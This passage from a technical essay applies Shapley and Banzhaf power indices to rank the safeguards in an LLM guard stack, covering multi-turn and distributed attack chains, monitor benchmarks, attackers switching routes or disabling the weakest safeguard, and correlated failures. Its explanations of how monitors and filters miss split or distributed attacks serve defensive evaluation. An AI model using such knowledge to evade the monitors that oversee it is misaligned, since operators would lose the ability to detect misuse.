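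The researchers switched the classifier off in three ways. Treating its inputs as allowed, subject to later checks, changed 674 decisions. Leaving the inputs unresolved changed 135. Barbican's own fallback, which treats a missing verdict as a malicious one, changed only 12.

They also tried leaving the classifier in place and overwriting its answer. Fixing the answer at "benign" lost 140 detections, while fixing it at "malicious" changed 12 decisions, all for the better. The fixed "benign" answer comes closest to removing a safeguard in the catch-set game, because the classifier never blocks and everything around it stays the same. By that standard, the first method of switching it off overstated the classifier's contribution by a factor of almost five. Few developers report enough detail to check for this problem. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş looked at 19 layered defences. Developers measured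 contributions by removing or isolating components in 16 of them, but fully stated what happened to the inputs of a removed stage in only one.

A stage like Barbican's classifier acts only on what earlier stages send it, so whether it blocks an attack can depend on them. Catch sets as defined above can't express this dependence, but Dubey proves that any cooperative game can be written as a collection of facilities if some are allowed to have negative costs. For example, a two-tier monitor may require a topic classifier T to flag a conversation before a second model L can block it. We can enter the attack three times: with catch set {T} and weight 1, with {L} and weight 1, and with {T, L} and weight −1. The total is then 1 − 1 = 0 with only T on and 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 with both on, as it should be. Each tier's score is 1 − 1/2 = 1/2 under both indices.

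Some safeguards never return a verdict. The seven-layer stack that Alotaibi and Ahmed tested includes an extra system prompt that primes the model to refuse, and a component that queries the model on several slightly scrambled copies of the request and takes a vote. For these safeguards, "absent" means the model receives the original request once, without the extra prompt. Their effect shows only in the model's final answer, and they can change what later safeguards receive. So an operator can't work out their catch sets by testing them one at a time, and has to run the actual configurations of the stack.

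Refusal training is harder still, because it is part of the model. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) points out that any success figure for a guarded model combines the guardrail's refusals with the model's own. The guardrail's share can be any of the three figures in the title, depending on how the test is set up. To score refusal training, an operator needs a version of the model without it for the configuration in which it is off. Without that version, refusal training stays on in every configuration and is no longer a player. In that case, the log should leave out any attack that the model refuses unaided, so that no filter gets credit for it.

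### From wins and losses to breach rates

The same attack may succeed on one run and fail on the next. Alotaibi and Ahmed reran 700 prompts with the model set to pick its most likely word every time, and 6.3% of the responses still differed from the originals. It therefore makes sense to replace "win" and "lose" with a breach rate. If $b(S)$ is the breach rate when configuration $S$ is on, we can define

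$$v(S) = b(\emptyset) - b(S)$$

so that a configuration is worth the reduction in breaches it achieves. Both index formulas work as before, since they don't require $v$ to be 0 or 1. The bracket in each formula is now the number of percentage points by which adding the safeguard lowers the breach rate.

The ten-attack log gives these breach rates.

| Configuration | Breach rate |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
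| I | 40% |
| O | 10% |
| M | 70% |
| I and O | 10% |
| I and M | 30% |
| O and M | 0% |
| I, O and M | 0% |

Adding the input filter lowers the rate by 60 points when no other safeguard is on, by 40 points when only M is on, and by nothing when O is on, with or without M. The average over these four configurations is 25 points, which matches the Banzhaf score of 2.5 attacks out of ten.

Unlike catch sets, breach rates can also show that a safeguard does harm. Suppose a rewriter R paraphrases each request before a filter F reads it. The breach rate is 80% with neither on, 50% with R alone, 30% with F alone and 40% with both, because F misses some attacks once R has paraphrased them. Adding R lowers the breach rate by 30 points when F is off and raises it by 10 points when F is on, so R scores 10 under both indices, while F scores 30. R's score is positive even though an operator who runs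 F would do better without R.

An operator can score harmless requests the same way, counting false refusals instead of blocks. Rozemberczki and Sarkar defined a similar second game for their classifiers, in which a coalition wins by mislabelling a data point. They found that complex classifiers often played a large role in both right and wrong decisions.

### Credit for overlapping blocks

Sharing credit equally can hide redundancy. A safeguard's Shapley score of 2 could come from two attacks that only that safeguard catches or from four that one other safeguard also catches. Removing the safeguard would let two attacks through in the first case and none in the second. In the ten-attack log, the input filter scores 2.67, although removing it from the full stack would let no more attacks through.

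Abizadeh and Vetta reject that conclusion for voters. If all three people in a majority-rule vote say yes, the motion would still pass if any one of them had voted no. No single voter is decisive, but it would be odd to infer that none of them helped to pass it. Philosophers call such an outcome overdetermined, because it has more causes than it needs. To give voters partial credit, Abizadeh and Vetta remove supporters one at a time, at random, as long as the outcome stays the same. A voter's score for that outcome is the chance of becoming decisive at some point. In the three-person vote, each voter scores 2/3.

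When $c$ safeguards all block an attack, this procedure removes them until only one is left. That one is decisive, and each is equally likely to be the last, so each scores $1/c$, the same as its Shapley value. The complete measure, called the Recursive Measure, averages such scores over every possible pattern of votes and gives slightly higher values, such as 5/8 each for two overlapping safeguards.

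This is a good reason to give equal credit when asking which safeguards helped block the attacks. Equal credit is less useful to an operator who wants to know what would happen if one were removed. The operator can read that directly from the catch sets, and computing a score as well loses no information as long as the log keeps those sets.

*The Blocker Postulates for Measures of Voting Power*, a companion paper by Abizadeh and Vetta (2022), proposes a minimum power for any player who can block an outcome alone. Every member of a catch set is such a blocker, since it can stop the attack whatever the others do. Because the $c$ members together control the outcome completely, Abizadeh and Vetta argue that each should have at least $1/c$ of the power of a player who decides everything alone. The Shapley value meets this minimum exactly. The Banzhaf value falls below it when three or more safeguards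 overlap, so by this standard it gives too little credit to safeguards that back each other up. With five, it gives each 1/16, less than a third of the required 1/5.

Another of their conditions, which the Banzhaf value satisfies but the Shapley value does not, is that adding a new blocker to a game should leave the relative power of the existing players unchanged. In a guard stack, adding a safeguard can therefore reverse the Shapley ranking of the existing ones. Suppose three identical filters catch the same five attacks and a fourth filter alone catches two others. Under Shapley, the fourth filter ranks first with a score of 2, against 1.67 for each identical filter. If the operator then installs a new safeguard that catches all seven attacks, the fourth filter's score falls to 1 and each identical filter's to 1.25, which reverses their order. The Banzhaf scores halve, from 2 to 1 for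 the fourth filter and from 1.25 to 0.625 for each identical filter, so the fourth filter stays ahead.

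## How do the indices treat attacks with several steps and several routes?

An attack chain gives each safeguard several chances to block it. If the attacker needs every step, a block at any one of them ends the chain, so a safeguard belongs to the chain's catch set if it would block at least one step. If $C_1, \ldots, C_T$ are the catch sets of the $T$ steps, the catch set of the chain is their union:

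$$C = C_1 \cup C_2 \cup \cdots \cup C_T$$

Suppose an attack is a chain of four steps. No safeguard blocks step 1, the input filter blocks steps 2 and 3, the output classifier blocks step 3, and the monitor blocks step 4. All three safeguards are in the catch set, so each scores 1/4 under Banzhaf and 1/3 under Shapley, as with any attack that three safeguards catch. The input filter gets no extra credit for blocking two steps, because blocking step 2 already ends the chain.

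### From catching steps to catching chains

Suppose a classifier catches each step of a five-step chain with probability 0.2. If its verdicts on the steps are independent, it misses all five with probability 0.8⁵, or 33%, so it stops 67% of chains. If it repeats its first verdict on every later step, perhaps because all the steps share the same disguise, it stops only 20%. Other patterns give results in between. For example, if the classifier independently catches each step with probability 0.4 in half of all chains and catches none in the other half, it still catches 20% of steps overall but stops 46% of chains.

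A ranking based on single steps can be wrong for chains of steps. Suppose classifier A catches each step independently with probability 0.2, while classifier B catches every step in half of all chains and none in the rest. B catches more steps (50% versus 20%), but A stops more five-step chains (67% versus 50%). If A's verdicts are also independent of B's, the two together stop 84% of these chains, and both indices credit A with about 50 percentage points and B with about 33. To rank safeguards against chains, an operator should record outcomes for whole chains, because catch rates per step are not enough to calculate them.

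False refusals add up in the same way. If a classifier wrongly blocks 1% of harmless messages and its errors are independent, it will interrupt about 40% of harmless conversations that are fifty messages long.

### Monitors that read the whole conversation

Some chains consist only of steps that look harmless. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik, 2026) formally defines this case. The conversation as a whole violates a policy, and every turn scores below the threshold of a check that uses only that turn, but a score that also uses the earlier turns rises above its own threshold at some point. If a monitor computes such a score and every other safeguard checks single turns, the monitor is the only safeguard in the catch set and gets a full point from both indices. The operator has to replay the steps to the monitor in order to detect this catch, because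 testing them separately would show no catches.

Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, measured how much seeing earlier messages helps a monitor detect harmful tasks. They took 582 harmful tasks, each split into three to thirteen innocuous-looking requests, and made a second version of each with harmless requests mixed in. A language model carried out the requests as the agent, and in the main test the same model was also the monitor. With thresholds that flagged at most 10% of harmless conversations, the monitor flagged 78.4% of harmful conversations when it saw only the agent's current message and 95.6% when it saw the whole conversation so far.

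These two figures bound the indices for a stack of these two monitors. Adding the whole-conversation monitor to the single-message one raises the share of attacks caught by between 17.2 and 21.6 points. Averaging that increase with the whole-conversation monitor's solo contribution of 95.6 gives it a score between 56.4 and 58.6 under either index. The single-message monitor scores between 39.2 and 41.4, although it adds at most 4.4 points when the other is already running. Running both could also raise the share of harmless conversations flagged to as much as 20%.

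Pramod and colleagues also counted how often a monitor's first flag fell between the agent's first commitment to something harmful and the action that completed the goal. By this measure the single-message monitor did better, at 33.4% against 16.6% for the whole-conversation monitor. Nearly all the other flags came before this window. The whole-conversation monitor often flagged the user's message just before the agent's first harmful commitment, and allowing for this removed most of its disadvantage. In a guard stack an early block still stops the chain, so the higher figures, which include early flags, are closer to the right input for the index. A late flag should not count as a catch, because an operator cannot recall data that an agent has already sent. Some of the early catches may be luck. Of the 21 early flags the researchers inspected, many were on preparatory steps that caused no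 direct harm, and one came before any harmful content had appeared.

The monitors' ranking also depends on the kind of attack. The whole-conversation monitor was little better than chance at detecting prompt injection. A variant that was given the same conversation but judged only the agent's actions caught 94.3% of the split tasks and 99.7% of the injections.

A monitor can score well by detecting the length of a conversation instead of its harmfulness. Mishra and colleagues found that in CoSafe, a collection of test conversations, every harmful conversation had three user turns and every harmless one had a single turn. A rule that only counted turns would separate them perfectly. An operator who scores chains therefore needs harmless conversations of the same length for comparison.

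Evidence of harm can also be split between a request and its answer. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's later design, an exchange classifier that reads the two together. Human testers found only two high-risk vulnerabilities in it, so the size of its advantage over separate input and output classifiers is uncertain.

The Banzhaf value's merging rule doesn't apply here because the exchange classifier can also block an exchange in which the request and the answer each look harmless alone. The classifier therefore has to be a new player in the game, with its own catch sets.

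If an attacker spreads the steps of an attack over several accounts, even a whole conversation may contain too little evidence to detect it. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) tests a monitor that combines evidence across accounts. A standard monitor scores each request, and the system groups the request with similar ones from other users. When a group contains enough suspicious requests, a language model reviews them together and can refuse the latest one. In simulated traffic, the system caught distributed attacks about 30% earlier than a standard monitor and added almost no delay for about 99% of requests. Its advantage shrank as harmless traffic grew.

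When an attack has several steps, the game should treat the whole campaign as one attack. The group review depends on the standard monitor's scores, so the two stages are partly complementary. Suppose the standard monitor alone stops 20 of 100 campaigns, the group review alone stops none, and the two together stop 60. Both indices give the standard monitor 40 and the group review 20. The leave-one-out contributions, which count the stops lost when a stage is removed, are 60 and 40, compared with solo contributions of 20 and 0.

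### Detection libraries as voters

The earlier work on intrusion detection also treated chains as games. In *Indices of Power in Optimal IDS Default Configuration*, Zhu and Başar (2011) wanted to rank the parts of an intrusion detection system, a program that watches a computer network for signs of attack. Each of the system's libraries recognises certain kinds of attack. Snort, one such system, had about 10,000 detection rules in fifty categories at the time. Running every library can take more computing power than a busy network has, so the operator needs a good default selection.

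The players are the libraries, and a coalition is the set of libraries that the operator loads. Each attack sequence defines its own game. Every library covers certain steps, and no two libraries cover the same step. For a sequence $S$ and a set of loaded libraries $F$ that together cover the steps $T(F)$, the simplest version of the game is

$$f(F) = 1 \text{ if } \frac{|S \cap T(F)|}{|S|} \geq \omega, \text{ and } f(F) = 0 \text{ otherwise}$$

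A coalition wins if it detects at least a share $\omega$ of an attack's steps. Zhu and Başar also allow important steps to count for more.

In the first example, a sequence has five steps. Library L1 covers the first two, L2 the third and L3 the fourth. No library covers the fifth, so the system has to detect the attack before it reaches that step. The required share is 3/5, or three steps. This is equivalent to the three-member committee described earlier, where L1 has two votes, L2 and L3 have one each, and the quota is three.

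Zhu and Başar correctly give the normalised Banzhaf indices as 3/5, 1/5 and 1/5. But they print the Shapley values as 1/3, 1/6 and 1/6, which add up to 2/3 instead of 1. The correct values are 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6, as in the committee.

### Why a required share is not a one-block rule

A guard stack needs only one block, while this example needs three detections. Changing the required share changes the ranking.

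| Steps that must be detected | L1 | L2 | L3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 2 of 5 | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| 3 of 5 | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| 4 of 5 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

These are Shapley values. The first row is the one-block rule, where any library can meet the requirement alone, so L1 gains nothing from covering a second step. In the last row, all three libraries are needed. Covering two steps gives L1 an advantage only when the requirement is two or three steps.

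The difference arises because a detection ends the attack under the one-block rule, whereas in Zhu and Başar's model it counts towards a performance level that the operator chooses. They also assume that no library can win alone, which would rule out the one-block game. One of their later examples breaks this assumption, because library L1 covers two of the three steps in a sequence and so reaches the required 3/5 by itself.

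A quota can still describe how a single safeguard works internally. In the system that Brown and colleagues tested, one suspicious request may not trigger a review of its group, but several together can. To rank the signals that feed into such a monitor, one could treat them as voters with a quota. The monitor as a whole would still be one player in the guard-stack game that can block alone.

A strict cut-off also makes the values sensitive to small losses of accuracy. Zhu and Başar allow for unreliable libraries by multiplying the share of steps each one covers by its detection rate. Suppose every library in the first example detects 90% of the steps it covers. L1 and L2 together then score 0.9 × 3/5 = 0.54, just under the required 0.6, as do L1 and L3. Only all three libraries together reach the requirement, so L1's Shapley value drops from 2/3 to 1/3.

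A better value for a coalition would be the probability that it detects at least three steps. If detections are independent, this probability is 73% for L1 with either other library and 95% for all three. The Shapley values are then about 0.56 for L1 and 0.19 for each of the others, much closer to the original 2/3 and 1/6.

### A tree of attack sequences

An attack may branch, with later steps that depend on the attacker's goal. Zhu and Başar represent this as an attack tree, in which each path from the first step to a final step is a separate sequence. They extend the example to four sequences that all start with the same two steps, both covered by L1. L2 and L3 now each cover one more step, and a new library, L4, covers a step that occurs only in the second sequence. The required share is still 3/5.

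Each library's combined value is the sum of its values in all the sequences, weighted by how often each sequence occurs. The table gives the correct Shapley values and the averages when the sequences are equally common.

| Sequence | Number of steps | L1 | L2 | L3 | L4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5 | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 0 |
| Second | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Third | 4 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| Fourth | 5 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
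| Average | | 0.625 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0 |

The first row is also wrong in the published table, which has 1/3, 1/6, 1/3 and 0. The error doesn't affect the paper's conclusion. If each library costs one unit and the operator can afford two, L1 and L2 have the highest total value with either set of figures. They also reach the required share in all four sequences.

L4 scores zero because L1 detects enough of the second sequence by itself and L4 does not. Under the one-block rule, L4 would share the credit for that sequence equally with L1.

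For the Banzhaf index, Zhu and Başar average the normalised shares, which gives every sequence the same total weight, however many swings it contains. Averaging the raw values would keep the result interpretable as a probability. If the sequences are equally common, the raw averages are 0.69, 0.31, 0.19 and 0, which rank the safeguards in the same order as the averaged shares.

### Attackers with more than one route

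Averaging over sequences assumes that the attacker's choice of sequence doesn't depend on which safeguards are on. But an attacker who finds one route closed may try another. *Path Disruption Games* (Bachrach and Porat, 2010) models an adversary who travels through a network from a source to a target. Each player can put a checkpoint at one point in the network, and a coalition wins only if its checkpoints block every path. The paper proposes using power indices to find the most important places for checkpoints.

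Persien, Rey and Rothe (2016), in *Cost of Stability and Least Core in Path-Disruption Games*, give an example with five players. Players 1 and 2 together cut every path, and so do players 3, 4 and 5, but players 1 and 3 leave a path open. They also prove that a player has a veto exactly when that player is the only possible checkpoint on some path from source to target. In a guard stack, each path is a known route to the same harmful goal, and the possible checkpoints on it are the safeguards in its catch set. A safeguard therefore has a veto if there is a route that only it catches.

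Suppose attackers have two known routes to a goal. Safeguards X and Y each catch route A, which accounts for 80% of logged attacks. Only Z catches route B, which accounts for the other 20%. When the scores are calculated from the log, X and Y share the credit for route A and score 0.4 each, while Z scores 0.2.

If the attacker can choose whichever known route is open, a configuration stops the attacker only if it contains Z and at least one of X and Y. Z has a swing when X, Y or both are on, which is three of the four possible configurations of X and Y. X has a swing only when Z is on and Y is off, and Y only when Z is on and X is off.

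| Assumption about the attacker | Index | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses routes as often as in the log | Banzhaf and Shapley | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Picks any open route | Banzhaf | 1/4 | 1/4 | 3/4 |
| Picks any open route | Shapley | 1/6 | 1/6 | 2/3 |

Against an attacker who can switch routes, the ranking reverses and Z comes first. The shares of the two routes in the log no longer matter, so Z would have the same score even if 99% of logged attacks had used route A. Judging by the log, X and Y without Z would stop 80% of attacks, but they would stop none from this attacker.

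Some real attackers can probably switch routes, while the rest keep to the proportions in the log. If a fraction $q$ can switch, X has a Banzhaf value of $0.4(1-q) + 0.25q$ and Z has $0.2(1-q) + 0.75q$. Both the Banzhaf and the Shapley values of X and Z are equal at $q = 2/7$, so Z ranks first once more than about 29% of attackers can switch.

The disagreement also depends on how often the safeguards are on. In the log, if each of the other safeguards is on with probability $p$, X adds $0.8(1-p)$ on average and Z adds 0.2, so Z is ahead once $p$ passes 3/4, even if no attacker switches. The leave-one-out contribution is the case $p = 1$, and it ranks Z first whether or not attackers switch. An operator who almost always runs the full stack would therefore notice that Z is important without modelling the attacker's choice.

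### Same goal or different goals?

The choice between averaging over the attacks and requiring the stack to block all of them depends on what the attackers want. If attacks A and B lead to different harms and each attacker wants only one of those harms, the average is appropriate, because blocking A still protects against its harm while B is open. If A and B lead to the same harm and attackers can easily switch between them, the stack must block both.

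*Path-Disruption Games: Bribery and a Probabilistic Model* (Rey, Rothe and Marple, 2017) models uncertainty about the adversary's goal by giving each point in the network a probability that the adversary wants to reach it. For a guard stack, we could calculate each safeguard's index separately for every goal, with all known routes to that goal in one game, and then average the results, weighted by these probabilities. *Bribery in Multiple-Adversary Path-Disruption Games is Hard for the Second Level* (Marple, Rey and Rothe, 2014) defines a stricter game with several adversaries, in which a coalition must block every adversary's every path. An operator would use this rule only if a single breach of any kind would be unacceptable.

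Zhu and Başar's attack tree gives very different results under these rules. The next table shows Shapley values for the four libraries, treated as safeguards that can block a step when they detect it.

| Rule for winning | L1 | L2 | L3 | L4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detect 3/5 of the steps, averaged over sequences | 0.625 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0 |
| Block any step, averaged over sequences | 0.417 | 0.292 | 0.167 | 0.125 |
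| Block at least one step in every sequence | 0.667 | 0.167 | 0 | 0.167 |

L1 ranks first throughout because it covers the two steps that all four sequences share. L3 and L4 swap ranks in the last row, where the attacker can reach the same goal by any of the four sequences. Only L1 and L4 cover the second sequence, so L2 and L4 together can block all four sequences without L1. L3 becomes a null player because L2 covers every sequence that L3 covers, plus one more.

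### Unguarded and partly guarded routes

If a configuration must block every known route to win, no configuration can win when even one route is unguarded, and every safeguard scores zero. The indices then can't rank the safeguards, even though some may still make attacks much less effective.

Breach rates solve this problem. Suppose the two-route example also has an unguarded route that works only 10% of the time, while A and B always work if they are open. An attacker who picks the most reliable open route always succeeds unless the stack closes both A and B, which cuts the breach rate to 10%. Closing both is therefore worth 90 percentage points, and every score is 0.9 times its previous value. Z has a Banzhaf value of 67.5 points, and X and Y have 22.5 each.

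Safeguards on a route can also be unreliable. *Network disconnection games* deals with checkpoints that may fail to detect the adversary, and values a coalition by the largest number of separate cuts it contains, which is a lower bound on how many checkpoints the adversary must pass. In the two-route example, the full stack has a value of 1 because route B has only one safeguard, Z. A second safeguard on route B would raise this to 2, because every route would then have two. In the win-or-lose game, the full stack would have the same value with or without the second safeguard, even though that safeguard could stop an attack that Z missed.

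*Path coalitional games* (Aziz and Sørensen, 2011) describes a different contest, in which the defender can inspect only one point and the attacker chooses a path. In the two-route example, the defender's best plan is to inspect Z half the time and X or Y the other half, which makes the attacker equally likely to be caught on either route. This gives Z a weight of 1/2, less than either index does. The plan would suit an operator who can run only one resource-intensive check on each request, whereas the indices average over configurations of any size.

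An attacker may also be able to disable a safeguard. Rey and colleagues model this as bribery, where an adversary with a limited budget pays players to stay out of any blocking coalition. If all safeguards are equally hard to disable, the easiest route to open is the one with the smallest catch set. In the two-route example, the attacker would disable Z, because opening route A requires disabling both X and Y. Finding the best bribe is computationally hard in large networks where players have different costs, and Marple and colleagues prove that it is even harder with several adversaries. But a stack of ten safeguards has only 1,024 configurations, so an operator can check them all, at least for the routes already in the log.

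## What happens to the ranking when learned classifiers fail together?

Suppose two safeguards miss shares $p_1$ and $p_2$ of the attacks they face, and their misses have correlation $r$. If the misses are independent, $r$ is 0. If both safeguards miss exactly the same attacks, $r$ is 1. The share of attacks that get past both is

$$p_{12} = p_1 p_2 + r\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

This is exact for any two safeguards that see the same attacks. If each misses 10% of attacks, both miss 1% when $r = 0$ and 5.5% when $r = 0.5$. At $r = 0.5$, an operator who multiplied the two miss rates would expect less than a fifth of the breaches that occur.

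The power indices hardly change. Each safeguard blocks 90% of attacks alone, and adds $0.1 - p_{12}$ when the other is already on. With two players, the Banzhaf and Shapley values both equal the average of these two contributions:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(0.9) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.1 - p_{12}) = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - p_{12})$$

The average of a safeguard's solo and leave-one-out contributions is 0.495 when $r = 0$ and 0.4725 when $r = 0.5$, a fall of less than 5%, although breaches rise more than fivefold. The leave-one-out contribution halves, from 0.09 to 0.045, but the solo contribution has equal weight in the average and is at least ten times larger. The solo contribution doesn't depend on $r$, because shared misses matter only when both safeguards are on.

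### Three safeguards and two scales

In a stack of only two safeguards, correlation can't change the ranking because it lowers both scores by the same amount, so an example needs a third safeguard to show an effect. Suppose A and B each miss 10% of attacks, with correlation $r$ between their misses, and C misses 20%, independently of the other two. The first three measures below are in percentage points of attacks blocked.

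| Measure | Safeguard | $r = 0$ | $r = 0.5$ | $r = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banzhaf | A or B | 29.7 | 28.4 | 27.0 |
| | C | 24.2 | 25.1 | 26.0 |
| Shapley | A or B | 35.1 | 34.1 | 33.0 |
| | C | 29.6 | 30.8 | 32.0 |
| Leave-one-out | A or B | 1.8 | 0.9 | 0 |
| | C | 0.8 | 4.4 | 8.0 |
| Either index, log scale | A or B | 2.30 | 1.45 | 1.15 |
| | C | 1.61 | 1.61 | 1.61 |

When $r = 1$, A and B are exact copies, so dropping A would not change the breach rate, while dropping C would raise it from 2% to 10%. Both indices still rank A above C if we measure changes in percentage points. Leave-one-out ranks C first once $r$ exceeds 0.11.

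The last two rows use a different measure of what a configuration is worth. If $b(S)$ is the breach rate with configuration $S$ on, let

$$v(S) = -\ln b(S)$$

On this scale, cutting breaches from 10% to 1% counts as much as cutting them from 100% to 10%. When safeguards fail independently, their miss rates multiply and the logarithms add, so each safeguard contributes the same amount in every configuration. C always contributes $-\ln 0.2 = 1.61$. A contributes 2.30 when B is off. When B is on and $r = 0.5$, A contributes only 0.60, so its index falls to the average of the two values, 1.45. C ranks above A once $r$ exceeds 1/3.

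Percentage points suit an operator who wants to share out credit for all the attacks blocked. The log scale suits an operator whose stack already blocks most attacks and who wants to know by what factor each safeguard reduces the remaining breaches. On the log scale, a configuration that blocks every logged attack has infinite worth, and if only a handful get through, one more breach can change the configuration's worth a great deal. An operator also can't score attacks one at a time and add up the results, because the logarithm of an average isn't the average of the logarithms. The simple formulas for catch sets, $1/c$ and $1/2^{c-1}$, no longer apply, and the operator has to work out the breach rate of each configuration first.

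### Finding near-copies

An interaction index measures how much one safeguard's contribution changes when another is switched on. The Banzhaf version for safeguards $i$ and $j$ averages this change over all configurations of the others:

$$I_{ij} = \frac{1}{2^{n-2}} \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i,j\}} \left[ v(S \cup \{i,j\}) - v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S \cup \{j\}) + v(S) \right]$$

A negative value means the two safeguards do less together than the sum of their separate contributions, and a positive value means they do more, as with two tiers of a monitor when neither can block without the other.

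The choice of scale matters even more here. For two safeguards that each miss 10%, with no others in the stack, the index in percentage points is −81 when their misses are independent, −85.5 when $r = 0.5$ and −90 when they are copies. Independent safeguards look almost as redundant as copies because the index counts the attacks that both catch, and two good safeguards both catch most attacks. On the log scale the index becomes

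$$I_{12} = \ln \frac{p_1 p_2}{p_{12}}$$

which compares the joint miss rate that independence predicts with the actual one. It is 0 for independent safeguards, −1.70 when $r = 0.5$ and −2.30 for copies. An operator who is looking for shared blind spots should therefore use the log scale.

The interaction index shows which safeguards overlap but doesn't change their scores. Another remedy is to treat related safeguards as a bloc. In 1977, Owen proposed a version of the Shapley value for games in which some players belong to groups formed in advance. It averages only over orders in which the members of each group arrive consecutively. This divides the total among the groups first, then divides each group's share among its members.

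Suppose A and B are exact copies and the operator groups them. The bloc gets 54 points and C gets 44, so A and B get 27 each and rank below C. Without the grouping, A and B had Shapley values of 33 each, and C had 32.

Most of this effect comes from the grouping itself, though. If A and B fail independently and the operator groups them anyway, they get 29.7 each and C gets 40.4. C again ranks first, even though A and B are now better safeguards that share no weakness. So the operator needs a separate reason to form a bloc, such as a strongly negative interaction on the log scale, a common base model or the same training data. It also makes sense to group safeguards that the operator would have to drop together, such as when one vendor supplies them all.

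The members' separate scores may not add up to the power of the bloc. Under the 1958 voting rule of the European Union's Council of Ministers, the raw Banzhaf values of France, Germany and Belgium add up to 0.8125, but a bloc of the three always voting together would have had a value of 0.75 (Felsenthal and Machover, 2003, *A Priori Voting Power*). *Voting power and voting blocs* (Leech and Leech, 2006) uses the same index to study how the power of individual members changes with the size of their bloc.

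### The dispute over coin flips

Critics of the Banzhaf index have long objected that real votes aren't independent coin flips. Gelman, Katz and Tuerlinckx (2002), in *The Mathematics and Statistics of Voting Power*, argue that a model of how people vote is unavoidable, since even counting every combination equally assumes coin flips. With a million voters, the coin-flip model predicts a typical margin of about 0.1 percentage points, and real margins are usually far larger.

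Gelman, Katz and Bafumi (2004), in *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work*, tested the coin-toss model on elections in the United States and Europe and rejected it. If voters tossed coins, a vote's chance of being decisive in a district of $n$ voters would be proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$, but in the data it was roughly proportional to $1/n$. A voter in a district 100 times larger had about a hundredth of the chance, rather than the tenth the model predicts. The Banzhaf index therefore overstates the power of voters in large districts, and some theorists had used it to argue that large districts should get fewer representatives per person.

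Kirsch and Langner (2018), in *The fate of the square root law for correlated voting*, show how much can depend on exact independence. In their model, a common belief pushes all the voters in a country towards yes or no on each proposal. If that belief is always neutral, the voters are independent, as the Banzhaf index assumes. If every strength of belief is equally likely, the model becomes Straffin's, which underlies the Shapley value. To keep the decisions of a council of delegates close to the popular vote, each country's delegate should have votes in proportion to the square root of the country's population if voters are independent. With any other distribution of common belief, however weak, the votes should be proportional to the population itself once countries are large enough.

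Kaniovski and Das (2015), in *Measuring voting power in games with correlated votes using Bahadur's parametrisation*, simulated every voting game with up to six players. When votes were positively correlated, both indices tended to overstate a voter's chance of being critical, which means deciding the outcome given how the others voted. The Shapley value was closer to the true chance in most cases, as we might expect, since it assumes voters lean the same way.

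That finding doesn't carry over directly to a guard stack. Under the one-block rule, a safeguard is critical when all the others miss the attack, and correlation makes this more likely. Take three safeguards that each miss half of all attacks. Any two of them both miss 25% of attacks if their misses are independent, but 37.5% if the correlation is 0.5. The third is therefore critical more often than the Banzhaf index implies, but it is also more likely to miss the attacks that the other two miss. With two safeguards that each miss 10% of attacks, each is critical on 10% of attacks whatever the correlation. It blocks 90% of those attacks if the misses are independent, and fewer than half if the correlation is 0.5. Voting theorists count how often a voter could decide the outcome, but an operator needs to know how often a safeguard blocks an attack that all the others miss.

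Correlated votes also make power hard to define. An unsigned 2007 workshop note, *Discussion topic*, describes five voters who decide by simple majority but never split three to two. None of them is ever critical, since reversing any one vote would not change the result, yet it would be absurd to call all five powerless. Beisbart (2007), in *Measuring Influence under Probability Models with Dependent Votes*, credits this objection to Machover and responds with a hierarchy of measures. Bovens and Beisbart (2007), in *Measuring Influence for Dependent Voters*, generalise the Banzhaf measure by dropping its assumptions that votes are independent and that yes and no are equally likely. Two identical filters in a full stack present the same difficulty, because neither is critical on an attack that both catch.

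Defenders of the index, such as Felsenthal and Machover in their answer to earlier critics, reply that it is meant to measure a priori power, the part of a voter's influence that comes from the voting rule alone, rather than to describe behaviour. From 1995, the four largest members of the EU had ten votes each in the Council, which gave them equal a priori power but not equal influence. Someone designing a constitution wants to isolate what the rule contributes, and so ignores everything else about the voters and treats every combination of votes as equally likely.

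The economist Max Albert objected that we could just as well assume every number of yes votes is equally likely. Felsenthal and Machover (2003), in *The voting power approach*, answer that this would make a unanimous yes among 20 voters as likely as an even split, although an even split can happen in 184,756 ways and a unanimous yes in only one. Straffin's version of the Shapley value makes the same assumption as Albert, so this part of the dispute is a choice between the Banzhaf and Shapley indices. Miller, in *A Priori Voting Power When One Vote Counts in Two Ways*, accepts random voting for the purpose of judging a set of rules without knowing the voters, "though certainly not for many others".

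All safeguards have the same a priori power under the one-block rule, so it cannot be used on its own to rank them. Any difference in their ranking comes from their behaviour, which a priori power leaves out.

Part of the criticism doesn't apply to the catch-set game, because its coin flips decide only which safeguards are on, and the logged verdicts already include any shared misses. But the coin flips still give a lot of weight to configurations with several safeguards off, where shared misses do less damage than in the full stack.

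### Why separately built components fail together

Software engineers faced this problem before guard stacks existed. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, in the hope that they will make different mistakes, and the system takes a majority vote among the outputs. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed that even if the teams work in complete isolation, their programs will generally not fail independently.

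The argument depends on how difficult each input is. Let $\theta(x)$ be the share of all the programs that teams might have written that fail on input $x$. If we pick two programs at random, both fail on that input with probability $\theta(x)^2$. Averaging over all inputs gives

$$\Pr(\text{both fail}) = E[\theta^2] = \mu^2 + \operatorname{Var}(\theta)$$

where $\mu$ is the average failure rate. Independence would give only $\mu^2$, so the extra joint failures equal the variance of the difficulty. The programs fail independently only if every input is equally difficult, apart from inputs that never occur.

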